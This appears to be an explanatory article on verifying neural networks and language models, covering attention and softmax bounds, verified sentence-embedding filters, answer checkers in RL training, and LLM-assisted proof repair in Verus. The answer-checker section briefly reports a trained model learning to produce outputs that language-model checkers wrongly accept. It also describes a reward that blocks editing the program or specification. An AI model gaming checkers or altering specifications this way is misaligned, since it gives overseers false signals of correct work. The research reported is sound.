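Even a seven-layer image classifier is nearly impossible to verify unless it was trained to be verifiable. Language models are far larger, and their input is text, which has no obvious equivalent of a small change in pixel values. Verifiers can currently handle small text classifiers and single parts of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. For large generative models, developers rely on programs that check one answer at a time. These programs sometimes reject correct answers, so developers still have to work out whether a failure comes from the model or the checker.

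### How far verification reaches in transformers

The 2026 verification competition included two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. Even so, at a radius of only 1/255, the winning verifier left more instances undecided on this benchmark than on any other.

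Language models are hard to verify because they have many input values as well as many parameters. The competition also included image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them built on vision transformers, but only five of their input values vary, so a verifier can split the input range directly. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers, so a text of 20 tokens has 15,360 input values.

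Transformers also use attention, which ReLU networks lack. The model computes a query for one token and a key for every token, then multiplies the query by each key to get scores. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Both the query and the keys depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of two varying numbers.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tightened the bound on this product. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Then qk is at most q, and also at most k. An older method always uses the first bound. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1 it gives 0.9, although the product is 0.09 and the second bound gives 0.1. A ReLU can express the smaller of the two bounds:

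min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

Replacing the ReLU with its linear lower bound, αz, gives (1 − α)q + αk. The verifier can then adjust α by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

The team tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer transformer. They perturbed the embedding of one word at a time (the list of numbers that represents the word). On six-layer models, the largest perturbation radius they could verify was up to 3.6 times as large as with the older method. With one layer there was little difference. At any radius between the two methods' limits, the older method would have failed to verify a model that was in fact robust.

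Softmax causes a similar loss when a verifier bounds each weight separately. If two scores each range from −1 to 1, either weight can lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 1, the output is always 1 because the weights add up to 1, but the separate intervals allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved that the worst case over a box of scores lies at a corner, where every score is at its minimum or maximum, and that the number of corners to check grows linearly with the number of tokens. For 20 tokens, the verifier checks at most a few dozen corners instead of about a million. Their bound is the tightest possible from score ranges alone, and they tested it on small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

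Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, tested a generative model, GPT-2 small, but only one attention head at a time. The method bounds how far a head's output can move in a chosen direction. On all 144 heads, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei also proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard if the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time and used to measure how loose a bound is. Without that comparison, a loose bound can't be distinguished from a fragile model.

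A bound on one head is still much weaker than a proof about the text a model writes. Bounds get looser with depth, and current language models have many more layers than these classifiers. Trying every wording isn't feasible either, since a 20-word prompt with five synonyms for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. The specification is also harder to write, because a question can have many acceptable answers and each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

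An attack can still falsify a sample by finding a prompt that produces a bad answer. But nearly all the samples that withstand attack would remain undecided, and the failed proofs would hardly help identify the weak ones.

### Verifying a small filter

One way around the size problem is to verify a small classifier that takes sentence embeddings as input. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, developed the method behind safeNLP, the competition's large benchmark of sentence classifiers. One safeNLP classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The other deals with medical questions. The method works as follows:

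1. Take a sentence and generate rewordings with the same meaning, by adding typos, replacing words or having a language model rephrase it.
2. Convert all of them into embeddings (30 numbers per sentence in safeNLP).
3. Find the smallest box that contains these embeddings.
4. Train the classifier with PGD, letting the attack search the whole box.
5. Run a verifier to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the correct class.

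The classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters each, which helps to explain why the competition's winner settled every instance within the 20-second limit.

The box fits the rewordings more closely than a ball around one sentence. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three rewordings lay at (0.1, 0.8), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). The smallest box around them has an area of 0.06. A square centred on the first point would need ε = 0.2 to include the others, which gives an area of 0.16. Casadio and colleagues found that small ε-balls are easy to verify but contain few new sentences, while larger ones contain more but are harder to verify. Boxes built from rewordings did better on both measures. Training with attacks inside these boxes generally made the classifiers easier to verify than training with attacks in ε-balls or adding rewordings to the training data.

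A counterexample from such a box is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. In the two-number example, the corner (0.3, 0.9) is in the box, but none of the three sentences has that embedding. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between points in the box and real sentences the embedding gap, and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

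The embedding can't be reversed, so a developer can't decode the counterexample into text. Instead, the developer can generate many more rewordings, embed them and test the ones closest to the counterexample. If the classifier gets one of these wrong, users can trigger the fault. If it gets them all right, it still violates its specification, but the violation may never affect anyone.

Training on points that don't correspond to any sentence is usually reasonable, because they lie among sentences that share a label. But that label may be wrong if the box also contains a sentence with a different meaning. In one example from Casadio and colleagues, a language model rephrased a question about whether the listener is human as one about whether they enjoy conversation. If the box contains both questions, a proof that the classifier gives the whole box the first question's label guarantees that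 it gets the second one wrong.

A new rewording may fall outside every verified box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the classifier, so the large model behind the filter can still give a bad answer to a question the filter has recognised correctly.

### When an answer checker rejects a correct answer

Developers often train large models with automatic answer checkers. When the model attempts a maths problem, a program compares its final answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program checks only one answer to one prompt, so it gives no guarantee over a region of inputs. The model may fail on a slightly different prompt or on a second attempt at the same one.

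A rejected answer may be wrong, or it may be correct but written in a form that the checker doesn't accept, such as 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Rejecting correct answers affects training. GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct but the checker accepts only one. The average reward is 1/8, so the other correct answer scores below average, like the six wrong ones, and training makes it less likely. If the checker rejects both correct answers, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

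In 2025, Zhangchen Xu and colleagues found that a rule-based checker had wrongly rejected more than 38% of the model answers they examined from a large set of maths problems, and that such errors slowed training. To address this, they built TinyV, a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. It raised scores on maths tests by up to 10%.

Unlike a second sound verifier, a second checker of this kind can accept wrong answers. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, also in 2025, found that checkers based on language models were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers, but that during training the model learned to produce patterns these checkers wrongly accepted. The rules, in turn, wrongly rejected some correct answers, and this did more harm as the trained model got stronger.

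### Why a program proof can fail

Program verification is a closer parallel, because the checker proves that a program is correct for every permitted input. Verus, for example, verifies programs written in Rust. It needs a specification of what the program must do, and usually annotations to help with the proof. It turns these into logical formulas and passes them to a solver called Z3.

Language models can write the annotations. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody has to trust the model to get them right, because the verifier rejects annotations that are false or that it can't prove. But as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *VeruSteer*, a rejection doesn't prove that the program has a bug. An annotation may be missing, or the solver may have stopped without an answer.

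*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. It starts with i = 0 and sum = 0. While i < n, it increases i by 1 and then adds i to sum. The proof needs loop invariants, which are statements that are true before the loop starts and after every pass.

Suppose the only invariant is sum = i(i + 1)/2. It is true, but the proof fails because, for n = 2, the invariant allows the state i = 3 and sum = 6, in which the loop would stop and return 6 instead of 3. The real program never reaches that state because i stops at n, so the counterexample is spurious. Adding the invariant i ≤ n rules it out.

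Now suppose the program adds i to the sum before incrementing i. For n = 2 it returns 1, so a single run confirms a real bug.

### How ExVerus uses counterexamples

Verus rarely supplies usable counterexamples itself. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, it generated a query of 7,083 lines. Z3 answered "unknown" and left a log of 3,130 lines, in which i was 537 and most of the list's 1,681 elements had no definite value. The ExVerus system has a language model write a much smaller query:

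1. The language model translates the failed part of the proof into a short Z3 problem about the program's own variables, with simplifications such as a list of length two.
2. Z3 returns specific states, such as the list [−1, −1] with i = 1 and max = 0.
3. If an invariant has failed, ExVerus copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the values from the counterexample and runs Verus on it. If the complaint was that the loop doesn't preserve the invariant, a valid counterexample must satisfy the invariant before the pass and violate it afterwards.
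4. The language model judges whether the program can reach this state. If so, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing. If not, it needs strengthening.
5. The model proposes several repairs, and ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most validated counterexamples. The cycle repeats up to ten times or until Verus accepts the proof.

Step 3 confirms that a state breaks the proof, but ExVerus relies on the language model in step 4 to judge whether the program can reach that state. ExVerus has no validation for errors that don't involve invariants. Mistakes do limited damage because the final proof must still pass Verus.

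Yang and colleagues tested ExVerus on 309 tasks from four benchmarks. The table shows the number of tasks solved with two of the five language models they used, calculated from the published percentages.

| Feedback for the language model | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 148 | 213 |
| Counterexamples without validation | 167 | 214 |
| Full ExVerus | 179 | 229 |

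With the stronger model, unvalidated counterexamples solved only one more task than error messages alone. The full system solved another 15, but it also adds specialised repair instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from validation. A separate test on proofs with one faulty invariant gives some evidence that validation helps. Repairs that ruled out at least one validated counterexample passed Verus 64% of the time, compared with 39% for those that ruled out none.

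Proofs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program or the repair model. Four of the 150 tasks in one benchmark no longer verify because Verus has changed. The order of repairs can matter too. Jiang and colleagues compared alternative repair sequences from the same starting programs. In 39 of the 718 cases where the sequences differed, another order led to a proof but the default did not. Their method for learning a better order raised the number of verified cases only from 185 to 194 out of 1,270.

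### Training a model to write counterexamples

In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained TopoVerus, a 32-billion-parameter language model, to produce counterexamples itself. Given a failed proof, it writes a counterexample, an explanation and then a repaired proof. They first trained it on 461 repair examples, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning with access to the correct proofs.

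Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for every proof that Verus accepted. The reward was zero if the model changed the program or its specification, since it could otherwise have made the task easier instead of solving it. Another reward encouraged the model to write basic invariants before those that depend on them. In a binary search, for example, the proof must first show that the indices stay within the list. Until it does, a counterexample may reflect the missing limits instead of the error that the model is trying to fix.

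Training never checked whether the counterexamples were valid. It rewarded them only when the repaired proof passed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model may describe program runs incorrectly. The table shows the share of 471 problems solved in one run of up to ten repair steps.

| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on examples with ordinary reasoning | 39.3% |
| Trained on examples with counterexamples | 50.5% |
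| The same, plus reward for accepted proofs | 53.7% |
| The same, plus reward for the order of invariants (TopoVerus) | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without this training | 55.9% |

The largest gain came from writing counterexamples, before any reinforcement learning. TopoVerus's lead over Sonnet 4.5 depends on the mix of problems, because 266 of the 471 are deliberately obfuscated programs. On the other 205, TopoVerus solved 104 and Sonnet about 99. On the 53 problems from systems software, TopoVerus solved 16 and Sonnet 40.

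The counterexamples also helped other models. Of 118 failed proofs, DeepSeek-V4 repaired 14 with ordinary explanations and 23 with TopoVerus's counterexamples, an increase of 64%. Sonnet 4.5's repairs rose from 37 to 46, and Qwen3-Coder's from 16 to 18.

### Sorting a language model's failures

A developer can replay a failing prompt on a large model much as they would replay a failing input on a small network, using the deployed instructions and settings. The output of generative models is usually partly random, so the developer needs to run the prompt several times. A prompt that fails in 3 of 20 runs reveals a real weakness, although a single replay would probably miss it. If the output is a program, running it on the counterexample can show whether verification failed because of a bug or a missing annotation.

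Independent checks also apply to language models, provided the second checker works differently from the first. For example, an algebra program can recheck answers that a text comparison has rejected. If the two disagree, the developer can treat the answer as undecided and leave it out of training, which avoids penalising a correct answer or rewarding a wrong one. People could label a random sample of these answers to estimate how many are correct.

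Proving a property for a whole region of inputs does not work for language models. Verus can prove that one program is correct for every permitted input, but the model that wrote it may get the next program wrong. In the bracket from the first section, attacks can lower the upper limit on a large model's robustness, but the lower limit stays at zero. Even if retraining removes every known failure, the developer can't tell how many unknown ones remain.
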